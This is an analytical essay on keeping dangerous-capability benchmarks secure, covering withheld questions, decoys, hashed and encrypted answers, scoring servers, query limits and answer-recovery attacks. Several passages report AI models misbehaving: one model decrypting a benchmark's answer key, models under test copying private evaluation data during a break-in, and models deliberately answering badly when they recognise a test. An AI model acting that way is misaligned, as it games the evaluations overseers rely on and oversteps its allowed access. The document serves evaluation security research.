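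Developers still report WMDP scores, and some uses of them are sounder than others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) takes the score more or less at face value, treating higher accuracy as greater access to hazardous information. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* more modestly compares its model with similar ones already available for download, and finds its score of 78.1% no better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that WMDP's chemistry questions don't test interactive help or multistep work. It concludes that the model adds almost nothing to what open-weight models already offer for biological weapons, and bases this on agent tasks, refusals and a study with human participants as well as knowledge tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can usefully detect a particular change in a model and still be a poor measure of the model's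 overall ability. WMDP is a reasonable way to check whether an unlearning method had any effect, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe or dangerous.

### When the question is the hazard

Substitute questions may still be unsafe to publish, since some test authors think that questions on the most sensitive subjects give away too much even without answers. Each question contains hints, and a whole set also shows which routes the experts took seriously. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) warns that publishing questions with answers would create a public "FAQ" on a dangerous topic, and proposes publishing the answers in scrambled form, but this leaves every question readable.

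Li and colleagues responded mainly by leaving material out. They chose biology topics whose publication they thought unlikely to add significant risk, and they didn't add material on how to release a pandemic pathogen. They also withheld 122 biology questions that turned out to contain sensitive information. They used published papers for biology unlearning, but they supply the collection only on request. That seems sensible, because a reading list chosen by experts can be more useful to an attacker than any single paper on it, and because the same collection can be used to teach a model the material as well as to remove it.

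Liu and colleagues made a similar choice, leaving the prompt for their most sensitive task out of the paper. They say the tasks cover only capabilities that the public literature already documents. They accept that describing the tasks at all may draw attention to them, but judge that the benefit outweighs this risk. Without the prompt, readers can't check whether the most sensitive task is well made.

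In the one public use of the withheld questions, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was similar to that on the published biology questions. This is the best direct evidence that scores on the substitutes track scores on sensitive questions. But with 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and the result comes from one model and one method. The withheld questions also came from the same project, so they may well share the weaknesses of the published ones. The test shows that safe questions can stand in for sensitive ones, but not that they can measure a model's ability to do sensitive work.

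The further a substitute question is from the hazard, the safer it is to publish, but the less it reveals about the model's dangerous capabilities. Careful wording cannot completely remove this tradeoff.

### Hiding sensitive questions among harmless ones

Dilution is an attempt to keep some of the real questions by mixing them with many less sensitive ones and not disclosing which are which. If Li and colleagues had left their 122 sensitive questions in the current biology set, those would have made up about 9% of it.

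Suppose a test has 10 high-stakes items and 90 decoys, and answers are free text, so guessing earns nothing. If a model gets k items right, the number of high-stakes items among them is at least k − 90 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most k (or 10, if k is larger than 10).

| Total right, out of 100 | High-stakes items right, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 50 | 0 to 10 |
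| 90 | 0 to 10 |
| 95 | 5 to 10 |
| 99 | 9 to 10 |

If ten of a test's 100 questions are high-stakes, a model that scores anywhere from 10% to 90% could have answered all ten correctly or none of them. The total score alone therefore doesn't show how much the model knows about the dangerous part.

Such extreme cases can occur because a model's mistakes don't fall at random. If they did, the chance that the ten mistakes of a model scoring 90% would be exactly the ten high-stakes items would be about 1 in 17 trillion. But high-stakes items are often the hardest, and a model that its developer has trained to refuse weapons questions, or to unlearn them, would produce just this pattern. The opposite pattern, in which a model gets only the high-stakes items right, is less likely in a general-purpose model, though a specialised tool could come close to it. Reading the total as a measure of danger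 assumes that performance on the decoys tracks performance on the real items, which is the same assumption that makes substitute questions doubtful.

The author can get round this by scoring the ten high-stakes items separately. Publishing the list of those items, or a set of weights that favours them, would reveal which items are high-stakes, so the author has to keep the list private and outsiders have to trust the author's figure. Ten items are also far too few, since a model that gets 5 of them right has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%. If a model got half of 100 high-stakes items right, the interval would be about 40% to 60%, but keeping the same proportions would take 900 decoys. At WMDP's average cost of about $55 a question, the decoys would cost around $50,000, so money isn't the main obstacle.

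The main obstacle is making the decoys convincing. A reader who wants the dangerous items doesn't need to identify them with certainty, and an expert could quickly sort 100 questions into likely and unlikely ones. Software can also help with the sorting. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data with a keyword list and a small language model that separated dual-use biology from ordinary biology, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. To be misclassified by such a filter, decoys would have to resemble the real items closely, which would make many of them sensitive too.

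Diluting sensitive questions with decoys might be worthwhile for moderately sensitive items, where the main danger is that a casual reader notices something. It offers very little protection for the most sensitive ones, because each is as informative among ninety decoys as it would be alone. An author who needs those items in the test has to leave them out of the published version.

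## Publishing hashed answers

Another approach is to publish the sensitive questions but disguise the answers. Websites do something similar with passwords, storing them in scrambled form so that the site can recognise the right password without keeping a list that a thief could read. In 2023 Bricman proposed that test authors do the same, publishing each question with a scrambled form of its answer, called a hashed answer. Anyone who already has the right answer can confirm it, but everyone else sees a string of meaningless characters. Bricman calls a test in this form a hashmark.

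### How a hash hides an answer

A hash function is a public procedure that turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, so comparing hashes doesn't show whether a wrong answer was close.

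*Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) quotes the two properties that NIST, the US standards agency, requires of a hash function. It must be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, which keeps the answer hidden. It must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same output, so a match almost certainly comes from the right answer.

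A website that stores only hashes of passwords can check a login by hashing what the user typed and comparing the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can't reverse the function but can hash likely passwords until one matches. Ideally, the stolen list would be useless even to the attacker described in CS Field Guide's *Storing passwords securely*, who has "huge amounts of computing power". Plain hashing falls well short of that, so sites add two refinements.

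One defence is salt, a different piece of text that the site adds to each password before hashing it. Salt forces a thief to start again for each account, instead of hashing a million common passwords once and looking up every stolen hash in the resulting table. The salt doesn't need to be secret, and it doesn't protect an account from someone who is guessing the password for that account alone.

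The other is to make the function slow. Argon2, a widely recommended choice, fills a large area of memory with blocks of data, each computed from earlier blocks, then repeats the pass over the whole area as many times as the site chooses. *RFC 9106*, by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, sets out the full procedure. Each guess takes up so much memory that an attacker gains little from graphics cards, which can run many small calculations at once. In a test described in CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end GPUs*, eight top-end cards computed about 221 billion SHA-256 hashes a second but only about 490 Argon2 hashes a second, roughly the same as a single server processor.

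### From experts' answers to a published test

Bricman's protocol needs a group of experts and an auditor, who puts the test together without ever receiving a readable answer:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer with a slow function, using the question itself as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
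3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

A developer can then put a question to a model, hash the reply with the question as salt, and check whether the result matches the published string. The developer needs no one's permission and no connection to the author. Because the question is the salt, an attacker who suspects that "sodium chloride" is one of the answers has to hash it separately for every question.

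The agreement step catches typing errors and eccentric answers, but not a mistake that the experts share. Outsiders can't easily catch such a mistake after publication either, because if a hashed answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question just looks hard. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it could read how the test marked answers.

### Which questions fit

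An item needs an answer that is, in Bricman's words, "obscure, yet unambiguous". Bricman suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, or for its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. (Even then the author has to specify one form, because the same molecule can have several valid SMILES strings.)

The question about the baker's flat dough would fail because "use cooler water", "lower the water temperature" and "stop killing the yeast" are all correct but have different hashes. The author could instead ask for the hottest water that the yeast survives, in whole degrees, but the experts might not agree on a number, and an attacker would need to try only about a hundred numbers. Asking for the Latin name of baker's yeast would produce a single exact answer, but it would test vocabulary rather than baking.

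Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are the easiest to break. An attacker needs one hash to find the answer to a yes/no question and at most three for a question with four options, because if none of the three matches, the answer must be the fourth. If Li and colleagues had published WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with hashed answers, an attacker could have recovered the whole key with at most 3,819 hashes. At a minute per hash, that would take 64 hours on one processor core, but an ordinary desktop computer using all its cores could finish overnight.

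Essays fail for the opposite reason, since two experts never write the same one. Most tasks for AI agents fail too, because success is a working program or a compromised machine, and many different ones would count. Hacking contests come closest to fitting. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the solver has to retrieve a long secret string, so the answer is exact and practically impossible to guess. But the string is harmless, so hashing it protects the score without hiding anything dangerous. If the author releases the target machine, anyone who runs it may also be able to read the string directly from it.

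An author can loosen the format a little by publishing hashes of several acceptable wordings. This adds no work for an honest evaluator, who hashes the model's reply once and compares it with the whole list, but it gives an attacker more hashes that a guess could match. It would help when the answer is a chemical with several names, but not much when the answer is an explanation of why an experiment failed.

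Much of what developers now test is of that second kind. The biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 include long-form virology tasks, uplift trials and expert red-teaming. This is probably one reason why nobody seems to have published a dangerous capability evaluation as a hashmark in the three years since the proposal.

Some later benchmarks do use hashes, but to show that nobody has changed a file. *Know2Guess* (2026) hashed its questions, settings and grading code before scoring any models, and has since published them all. *TRUCE* (2024) similarly proposes that the owner of a private benchmark publish a cryptographic commitment, so that auditors can be sure the model faces the same test they inspected.

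### What guessing costs

Bricman suggests running Argon2 with 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory, and estimates that this takes about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary processor. The table shows what an attacker would need to recover one answer at that rate, assuming a rented core costs 4 US cents an hour.

| The answer is | Hashes needed, at most | Time on one core | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
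| Yes or no | 1 | 1 minute | Under 1 cent |
| One of four options | 3 | 3 minutes | Under 1 cent |
| Among a model's 100 best guesses | 100 | 100 minutes | 7 cents |
| On a list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | 7 days | $7 |
| On a list of a million compounds | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | $670 |
| Twelve random letters | 95 million billion | 180 billion years | Out of reach |

The attacker can also split the work across 1,000 cores, which hashes the list of 10,000 chemicals in 10 minutes and still costs about $7. The memory requirement doesn't prevent this, because 1,000 simultaneous hashes need only about 100 GB.

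Even these figures may overstate the strength of the defence. Biryukov and colleagues' example timings imply that one core processes roughly 1 to 2 GiB of memory a second, if each example makes a single pass. At that speed, Bricman's settings would take about 6 to 13 seconds, which would reduce the computation needed for every attack in the table by a factor of five to ten. The author could restore the full minute by increasing the number of passes.

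An honest evaluator needs one hash per answer. A test with 500 questions therefore takes 500 core-minutes, or about half an hour on a 16-core machine, and costs 33 cents. Slowing the function down multiplies the evaluator's and the attacker's costs by the same factor. If each hash took an hour, the evaluator would pay $20 for the whole test and an attacker would pay $400 to search the list of 10,000 chemicals for one answer. That might deter a hobbyist, but would hardly deter a group serious about building a weapon. An hour per hash would also be a nuisance for evaluators who let the model try each question many times.

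The choice of answer therefore matters much more than the choice of hash function, and research on passwords supports this. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (Tippe and Berner, 2025) simulated attacks on 16 million real passwords of at least eight characters that leaked in 2009. An attacker who spent $1 per account recovered 99.8% of them under SHA-256 and 96.9% under Argon2 with 2 GiB of memory. The simulated attacker was as efficient as a cryptocurrency miner, so an amateur would do worse. On an artificial set of much stronger passwords, a lighter Argon2 setting reduced the share recovered by 42.5%.

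The median password in the leak would take about 3.4 million guesses to find by Tippe and Berner's measure of strength, while a chemical on a list of 10,000 takes 5,000 on average. An answer a chemist would consider obscure may therefore be far easier to guess than the passwords people chose carelessly in 2009.

### When a model does the guessing

Password thieves try the most likely guesses first, and a malicious user could attack a hashed answer the same way, using an AI model to list likely answers to the question. Suppose the model's first answer is usually wrong, but the right one tends to be among its best 100. The user would have no easy way to identify it without the hash, but could find it in under two hours by checking each candidate against the hash.

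Bricman acknowledges this attack and that salt and slow hashing are the only defences against it. Bricman replies that a hashmark needs only to make the answers expensive enough that attackers look elsewhere, but 7 cents an answer is too little to deter them. Bricman also replies that a model which finds the answer in 100 tries already had some of the knowledge, so the hash revealed only the rest. That is true, but the rest could be the valuable part. Testing 100 candidate procedures in a laboratory could take months, and using the hash to rule out 99 of them would save nearly all of that work.

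The problem also gets worse with time, because models keep getting better at guessing and the author can't slow down the hash function in copies that people have already downloaded. An answer that was effectively hidden in 2023 might be among the first ten guesses of a model released in 2026.

Hashes also make leaks more useful. If someone posts a supposed answer to a question from an ordinary private test, readers cannot tell whether it is genuine. If the author has published a hash, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute and add it to a training set.

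The closest working precedent, a system for screening DNA orders, dealt with guessing by giving up offline checking. Companies that make DNA to order need to screen requests against a list of dangerous sequences, but a readable list would itself be hazardous. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) rejected ordinary hashing because an attacker could hash every possible sequence. The system's shortest DNA fragments, at 30 letters, have about 10¹⁸ possibilities, and the eight graphics cards in the password test could compute that many SHA-256 hashes in about 60 days.

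Their system, SecureDNA, mixes a secret key into every hash. The DNA company's software disguises each fragment and sends it to separate key servers, which apply the key but cannot identify the fragment. The software then removes the disguise and compares the result with the hashed list. The key servers limit how many requests they answer, so nobody can try every possibility. The designers also split the key between several servers, so a thief would have to break into more than one of them at about the same time.

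A test author could copy most of this. Guessing would then require the author's cooperation, which is a big improvement. But honest evaluators would need that cooperation too, and the author would have to run servers for as long as anyone wanted to use the test.

### Hashes as a training signal

Bricman recognises that a malicious developer could do more damage by training a model to reach the answers than by recovering the answers, since the model might then help with other questions too. The paper argues that hashmarks prevent "granular reward shaping", because only an exactly right answer matches the hash and a close answer earns no more credit than any other wrong one.

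That argument is weaker now, because much of the reinforcement learning that makes current models good at mathematics and programming uses this kind of all-or-nothing reward. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that problems in FrontierMath, a private test of advanced mathematics, have a single number or expression as the answer, which makes them easy to grade automatically and also suitable for reinforcement learning. A hashmark has to use the same type of answer, and it also lets the developer mark each question separately, in private and as often as it likes.

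Slow hashing adds only a little to the cost of training on the questions. Suppose a developer trains on 500 questions for 100 rounds, with 16 attempts at each question per round. Hashing all 800,000 answers at a minute each would take 13,333 core-hours, or about 13 hours on 1,000 cores, and cost $530. If the model writes 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each attempt, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, generating the reasoning would cost $8,000, so hashing adds about 7%.

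The true figure would be lower, because the developer needs to hash each distinct answer only once. Once an attempt matches, the developer has the answer in plain text and can mark every later attempt without hashing it.

All-or-nothing marking protects questions that the model almost never gets right. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need about a week of core time to get its first reward, and would learn nothing from the hash until then. A developer could shorten this time by first training the model on textbooks, or by having a second model judge which attempts look promising. Five hundred questions are also few for teaching a broad skill, so much of the gain might be memorisation.

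Choosing between versions of a model costs even less than training on the answers. Scoring 50 versions on 500 questions takes 25,000 hashes, or about $17 of computing, and the author never finds out. A developer that wants a low score can use the hashes to see which questions the model gets right and train it to fail them.

Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, took four weeks to get its agents past every public hacking benchmark, using extra training and human expertise, its co-founder told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Hashed answers would not have slowed it much, because its agents could have checked their results just as often.

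### False reports and unwanted attention

Developers mark their own models, so they can also report any score they like. A developer that claims a high score could show its answers to a regulator, who would check them against the hashes, but this would prove only that somebody at the company had the answers. A developer that claims a low score can't prove it, because it is easy to fail to produce correct answers, and low scores are the claims that most need checking. A model might also withhold correct answers it could give, and the hashes can't reveal that. Bricman accepts that, for now, hashmarks help only people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do, and hopes that zero-knowledge proofs might one day let outsiders verify a score.

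The questions also remain readable, and hashing the answers may make people more interested in finding them. Readers can infer from the hashing that experts consider these particular facts dangerous. Bricman cites a 2004 article on files from an al-Qaeda hard drive, which indicate that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how simple such weapons would be to make. Security enthusiasts with no interest in weapons might also attack the hashes for the challenge and post the results.

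Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions to spread attackers' efforts, but this brings back the problems with decoys. Bricman also considers hiding the questions themselves. One version releases the test in stages and encrypts each later stage with the combined answers to the one before, so a reader with no expertise would see only the first stage.

This would distort the score badly. If the first stage has ten questions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right and reaching the second stage. With one question per stage, the same model would answer about nine correctly on average before its first mistake ended the test, whether the test had 50 questions or 500. An evaluator would learn very little from that score about what the model knows.

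### Revealing only a total

Much of the trouble arises because hashes let people check the answer to each question separately. A natural improvement is to reveal only how many answers are right. Bricman considers cryptographic accumulators, which compress a set of answers into one short value. But anyone can still use that value to test whether a particular answer belongs to the set, so accumulators alone don't solve the problem.

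A method that revealed only the total score would also fail if people could use it repeatedly. Suppose an attacker submits answers to 500 questions and learns that 200 are right. The attacker then changes the first answer to nonsense and submits the set again. The total drops to 199 only if the original answer was right. Doing this for every question takes 501 submissions, including the first, and reveals which 200 answers are right. The attacker can then try new guesses on the other 300 and watch for the total to rise.

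Hashing answers in groups protects them better than hashing each one separately. An author could join the answers to three questions and publish a single hash for the group. An attacker could then confirm a guess only when all three answers are right, which multiplies the number of guesses needed. If each answer is among a model's best 100 guesses, three separate hashes take at most 300 minutes to crack on one core, while a combined hash could take a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. On 1,000 cores that falls to about 17 hours, so a determined attacker could crack a few groups but might not bother with a whole test.

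Hashing answers in groups of three makes the score less informative. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time would complete only about half of the groups, if its mistakes were independent. An evaluator also couldn't tell a group with one mistake from a group with three. The protection disappears if two of the answers are easy, because the attacker then has only the third to guess.

### Encrypted answer files

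Unlike hashing, encryption is reversible, so anyone with the right key can recover the original file. An encrypted file can hold anything, including an essay or marking instructions, whereas hashed answers must be short and exact. But nobody can check a guess without the key, and anyone who has it can read and copy every answer. An author who gives the key to 20 approved laboratories must trust all 20 to keep it safe.

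*First Proof* is a case where encryption works well. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues, a group of mathematicians, published ten questions from their own unpublished research, along with encrypted solutions. They invited anyone to try the questions on AI systems and released the solutions about a week later. Hashed answers would have been useless for marking, because a statement can have several correct proofs and a human expert has to judge each one. The encryption only had to last a week because the solutions were harmless and the mathematicians always meant to publish them, whereas the author of a weapons test could never publish the answers.

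Some benchmark authors encrypt their files and publish the key alongside them. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice, recommends this to stop automated crawlers from collecting test questions by accident, but notes that it works only against crawlers that aren't trying to decrypt the files. Keeping the key private is safer, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that the protection then fails if the key leaks. In 2026 a model under test decrypted the answers to a public benchmark by itself, according to the OECD incident record *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

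The First Proof project has since stopped relying on encrypted answers for its formal tests. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the February questions as an experiment without rules or grading that helped the organisers design a proper benchmark. For the second batch, mathematicians contributed ten problems and kept their solutions unpublished while the project tested four AI systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that at least two specialists reviewed each submitted proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that reviewers rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A third batch followed in October 2026 with five systems. Reviewers can mark long arguments that no hash could check, and there is no locked file for a model to open, but outsiders can no longer mark their own models whenever they like.

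## Scoring servers, query limits and query auditing

Anyone can check guesses against a hashed answer in private, as often as they like. To prevent this, the author can keep the answer key on a server that marks submissions and returns only a score. Each scored submission is a query, and the author can count a developer's queries and stop accepting them.

Machine-learning competitions have long used scoring servers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how they work at Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. Participants download the test questions without the answers, upload their own answers and receive a score. Kaggle calculates that score on only part of the test and saves the rest for the final ranking, because scores on the visible leaderboard tend to become inflated as participants adjust their answers in response.

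### Who sees the questions

On a server like Kaggle's, the questions are public and the developer submits answers. This saves the author the cost of running models and lets developers use whatever tools and prompts they think work best. But readers can learn from the questions, just as they can when the author publishes hashed answers. The author also can't tell how the answers were produced because, as Blum and Hardt note, a submission is only a list of labels. A company could raise its score by having a biologist write the answers, or lower it by replacing some of its model's correct answers with wrong ones before uploading.

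Alternatively, the server can send the questions to the model and mark the replies. This hides the questions from the public but not from whoever runs the model. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the author has to trust the developer not to keep the questions. A developer that keeps them can pay experts to answer them and train on the answers. A query limit offers little protection, since a single full run reveals every question. The author could send a different random selection each time, which would slow the leak but make scores harder to compare.

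Developers would find it harder to fake a low score if a server sent questions directly to the model. They would have to recognise the test while it was running and make the model answer badly. This is possible because 500 virology questions arriving from one account in an hour are fairly conspicuous. The evaluator could prevent both by running the model in-house, but then the developer would have to hand over its most valuable asset. Sealed hardware is an attempt to protect both sides.

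The stored answer key is a target for theft whichever design the author chooses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under test copied private evaluation data in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Working out answers from totals

As with hashed answers, an attacker can recover the whole key to a multiple-choice test by changing one answer at a time, even if the server reveals only the total score. If the attacker changes an answer from A to B, then B is right if the total rises and A is right if it falls. If the total stays the same on a four-option question, one more query shows whether the answer is C or D. Recovering the key to 500 such questions takes at most 1,001 queries, and about 750 on average.

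A cleverer attacker can learn about many questions with each query. Counting information in bits gives the minimum number of queries, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all four options are equally likely, each answer holds two bits, so the key to 500 questions holds 1,000. Each query returns a total score from 0 to 500, one of 501 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 8.97 bits. Recovering the whole key therefore takes at least 112 queries (1,000 / 8.97, rounded up).

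In practice, recovering the answer key takes more queries, because random submissions mostly score close to 125. Such predictable scores provide only about 5.3 bits each, so recovering the whole key would take nearly 190 queries.

The limit depends heavily on what the server reveals:

| What the server returns for each query | Most bits per query | Queries needed to recover 500 four-option answers |
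|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for every item | 500 | 3 (all A, all B, all C) |
| Ten subject scores, each covering 50 items | 57 | At least 18 |
| One exact total | 9 | At least 112 |
| Above or below one threshold | 1 | At least 1,000 |

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as a version of the board game Mastermind in which the player learns only how many pegs are correct. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt review the results in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). For n yes/no items, the best strategy takes a number of queries proportional to n / log n, which is fewer than one per item, and a fast algorithm achieves it. For items with more than two options, Feldman and colleagues knew of no comparably fast algorithm in 2019.

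Requiring free-text answers makes this harder, since the attacker has to come up with the right answer. But an attacker who has a list of guesses can check them in bulk. Suppose the attacker submits one guess for each of the 500 questions and the server returns a total score of 1. Replacing half of the guesses with nonsense shows which half contains the right one. Halving repeatedly in this way finds it in at most nine queries after the original submission, because 2⁹ is 512.

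### The boosting attack

An attacker can also raise a score well above chance without working out any particular answer for certain. Blum and Hardt call their method for doing this the boosting attack. Take a test with 10,000 yes/no items and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The attacker submits a random answer to every item and notes the total, then repeats this with new random answers until the server has scored 1,000 submissions.
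2. A typical submission gets about 5,000 items right, but luck moves the total up or down by 40 or so.
3. If a submission scored below half, the attacker flips every answer in it, which turns 4,960 right answers into 5,040.
4. For each item, the attacker takes the majority answer across the 1,000 adjusted submissions.

Each adjusted submission is right on about 50.4% of the items, which is nearly useless alone. But on average, about 504 of the 1,000 votes on an item are right. That number varies randomly by about 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

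Keeping the best of the 1,000 random submissions would give a score of only about 51.6%. The attack does much better because it uses the small amount of information in every score, not just the highest. Blum and Hardt's own version discards submissions that score below half instead of flipping them, and would reach about 57% by the same calculation. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to submissions with more informative scores, which would raise the result to about 62%.

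The attack raises the score without teaching the attacker anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, but the final submission remained random on the other 8,000 and got close to half of them right.

Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this. A developer can write a rule that turns the text of any question into a random-looking yes or no, use a different rule for each query, and later combine the rules by majority vote. Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks like this one, which treat each question separately, work without access to the questions. A server that sends its questions to the model is therefore just as vulnerable.

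Few honest developers would submit random answers, but the attack shows how much a developer could gain from scores alone in an extreme case. It produces a false score more easily than a dangerous recipe, since 60% confidence in a yes/no answer is of little use to someone building a weapon. Changing one answer at a time is much more useful to that person because it reveals the answer to the chosen question with certainty.

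### More answer options and more detailed scores

The attack is weaker when each question has more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of options. With their own fast attack, it grows with the square of the number of options. Moving from yes/no questions to four options therefore roughly doubles the queries needed, at least, and roughly quadruples them for the fast attack.

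They also tried the attack on ImageNet, a test where a program must assign one of 1,000 labels to each of 50,000 pictures. With 5,000 queries, their best attack raised the score of a standard model, which was about 75% accurate, by about 3 points. On a yes/no test with the same ratio of queries to items, the boosting attack gains about 10 points without starting from a model.

Extra answer options protect an evaluation only if the attacker can't rule them out. The most effective attack on ImageNet first used the model's own predictions to narrow each picture down to a few likely labels, sometimes only two. Dangerous capability evaluations have the same weakness, because a strong model may be able to narrow a free-text question from thousands of conceivable answers to two plausible ones. The protection is therefore weakest against developers whose models are already nearly good enough to answer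 the questions.

Detailed scores help the attacker. Governments may reasonably want separate results for virology, chemistry and hacking, but the table above shows that ten subject scores can carry about six times as much information as one total. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) tested the effect on four collections of language-model benchmarks. Their attack used random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two existing models. After submitting thousands of routers, the attacker built a final one by majority vote.

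The study compared two fairly cautious servers. One showed a total only when it set a new record, and the other showed the separate task scores of any router that no earlier one had beaten on every task. In the bad cases (the 90th percentile of the trials), the leaderboard overstated the best result by an average of 4.1 points with totals and 8.4 points with task scores. In 49% of trials with totals and 95% with task scores, the final router came first on the leaderboard but did not deserve to, judging by held-out questions.

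These attacks used 2,048 queries on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so almost any query limit would prevent them. Allouah and Duchi also leave open how often ordinary development would run into the problem. Their mathematical result is harder to dismiss. If a test has a small, fixed number of subject scores, lengthening it in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries is enough to keep the best results accurate. Once the number of subject scores reaches a multiple of that logarithm, the test has to grow with the square root of the number of queries in the worst case, so a hundred times as many queries requires ten times as many items.

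### What a query limit buys

For yes/no items, the boosting attack's gain has a simple approximate formula. With k queries on n items, where k is much smaller than n, the score rises above half by about

> √(k / n) / π

With 1,000 queries on 10,000 items, this is 0.316 / 3.14, or about 10 percentage points. The table shows the score that an attacker with no knowledge of the subject could reach:

| Queries allowed | 500 items | 10,000 items |
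|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 64% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100%, by changing one answer at a time | 60% |

The possible gain grows with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it requires cutting the queries to a quarter. Keeping the gain below 5 points allows about one query for every 40 items, or 12 queries on a 500-item test. Keeping it below 1 point takes about 1,000 items per query. Dangerous capability evaluations rarely have that many, because expert questions are expensive.

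A longer test reduces the gain from repeated queries, but it reduces ordinary sampling error at the same rate, so ten queries are enough to inflate a score by about two standard errors on a test of any length. If a regulator treats two standard errors as a meaningful difference between models, a developer could produce that difference with about ten queries.

A query limit that keeps total scores fairly accurate can still reveal individual answers. With ten queries, an attacker can work out the answers to at least four four-option questions of their choice, using one query as a baseline and at most two more for each question. Someone looking for hazardous information would choose the four most dangerous questions.

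Query limits also hurt honest developers. With only three scored attempts, the team that raised GPT-4 Turbo's result on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71% might have stopped well short of that and reported a result that made the model look much safer than it was. The author can reduce this problem by publishing a separate practice set, so that developers can improve their methods freely and use the server only for the official score. The practice items would need to be harmless, and similar enough to the real ones for the same methods to work on both.

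### Several accounts and cooperating companies

A query limit applies to an account, but the attack depends on the total number of queries. An attacker with 100 accounts and ten queries on each has 1,000 queries, and gains 10 points on the 10,000-item test instead of the 1 point possible with a single account. The submissions are random and independent, so the accounts need no coordination beyond pooling their scores at the end.

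Kaggle's Photo Quality contest had 200 teams and 1,830 submissions, about nine per team, and used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard. On a yes/no test of that length, nine random submissions would gain one team about 1.6 points. If all 200 teams had pooled their submissions in an attack, they could have gained more than 21 points. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the actual contest. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that also found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use.

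This is reassuring about people who try to win a contest by building a better model. Kaggle's contestants also have a reason not to attack the public leaderboard, since the final ranking uses items that the leaderboard doesn't cover. A company may have no such reason if its published score determines its security obligations or helps sell its hacking tool.

According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle in 2015 mainly limited how often participants could resubmit and, to a lesser extent, how precise their scores were. The site rounded scores to five decimal places, which made no practical difference to the attack. Competition rules typically forbid using several accounts, but organisers have to detect them to enforce the rule. This should be easier with AI developers, because relatively few are serious and an evaluation's author can insist on a contract with a named company. It would be harder to notice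 that two named companies were comparing results, or that a contractor was submitting on a developer's behalf.

Queries accumulate over time, just as they do across extra accounts. Ten queries a month add up to 600 in five years, and an author who resets the allowance with each new model may not notice the total. The only real fix is to replace the items, which takes as much work as writing the originals did.

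Published scores can let people get around a query limit. If the questions are public and the author publishes an open-weight model's score, anyone can download the model, collect its answers and combine them with that score. If the answers are reproducible, this gives an attacker about as much information as a query to the server. Twenty such scores therefore give every reader the equivalent of up to twenty extra queries.

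### Refusing queries one at a time

In query auditing, the server examines each new query and refuses it if the answer would reveal a secret, rather than cutting everyone off after a fixed number of queries. Designers of statistical databases developed this approach to release totals and averages about groups of people without revealing any individual's data.

A scoring server resembles such a database. A developer can submit its real answers to a chosen group of items and nonsense to the rest, so that the total score is the number of right answers in the group, much as a database might report how many people in a group have a disease.

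The simplest rule is to refuse queries about small groups. If a database won't report on fewer than five people, nobody can ask directly about one. But someone can ask how many of a company's 20 employees have the disease, then how many of the 19 other than the head baker, and subtract to learn whether the head baker has it. Changing one answer and watching the total works the same way.

A rule against overlap blocks that subtraction by refusing any group that shares too many members with an earlier one. It still fails when someone combines several queries. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three equations that show why. Suppose a developer learns the following about four of its answers:

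- Exactly one of answers 1, 2 and 4 is right.
- Exactly one of answers 2 and 3 is right.
- Exactly one of answers 1 and 3 is right.

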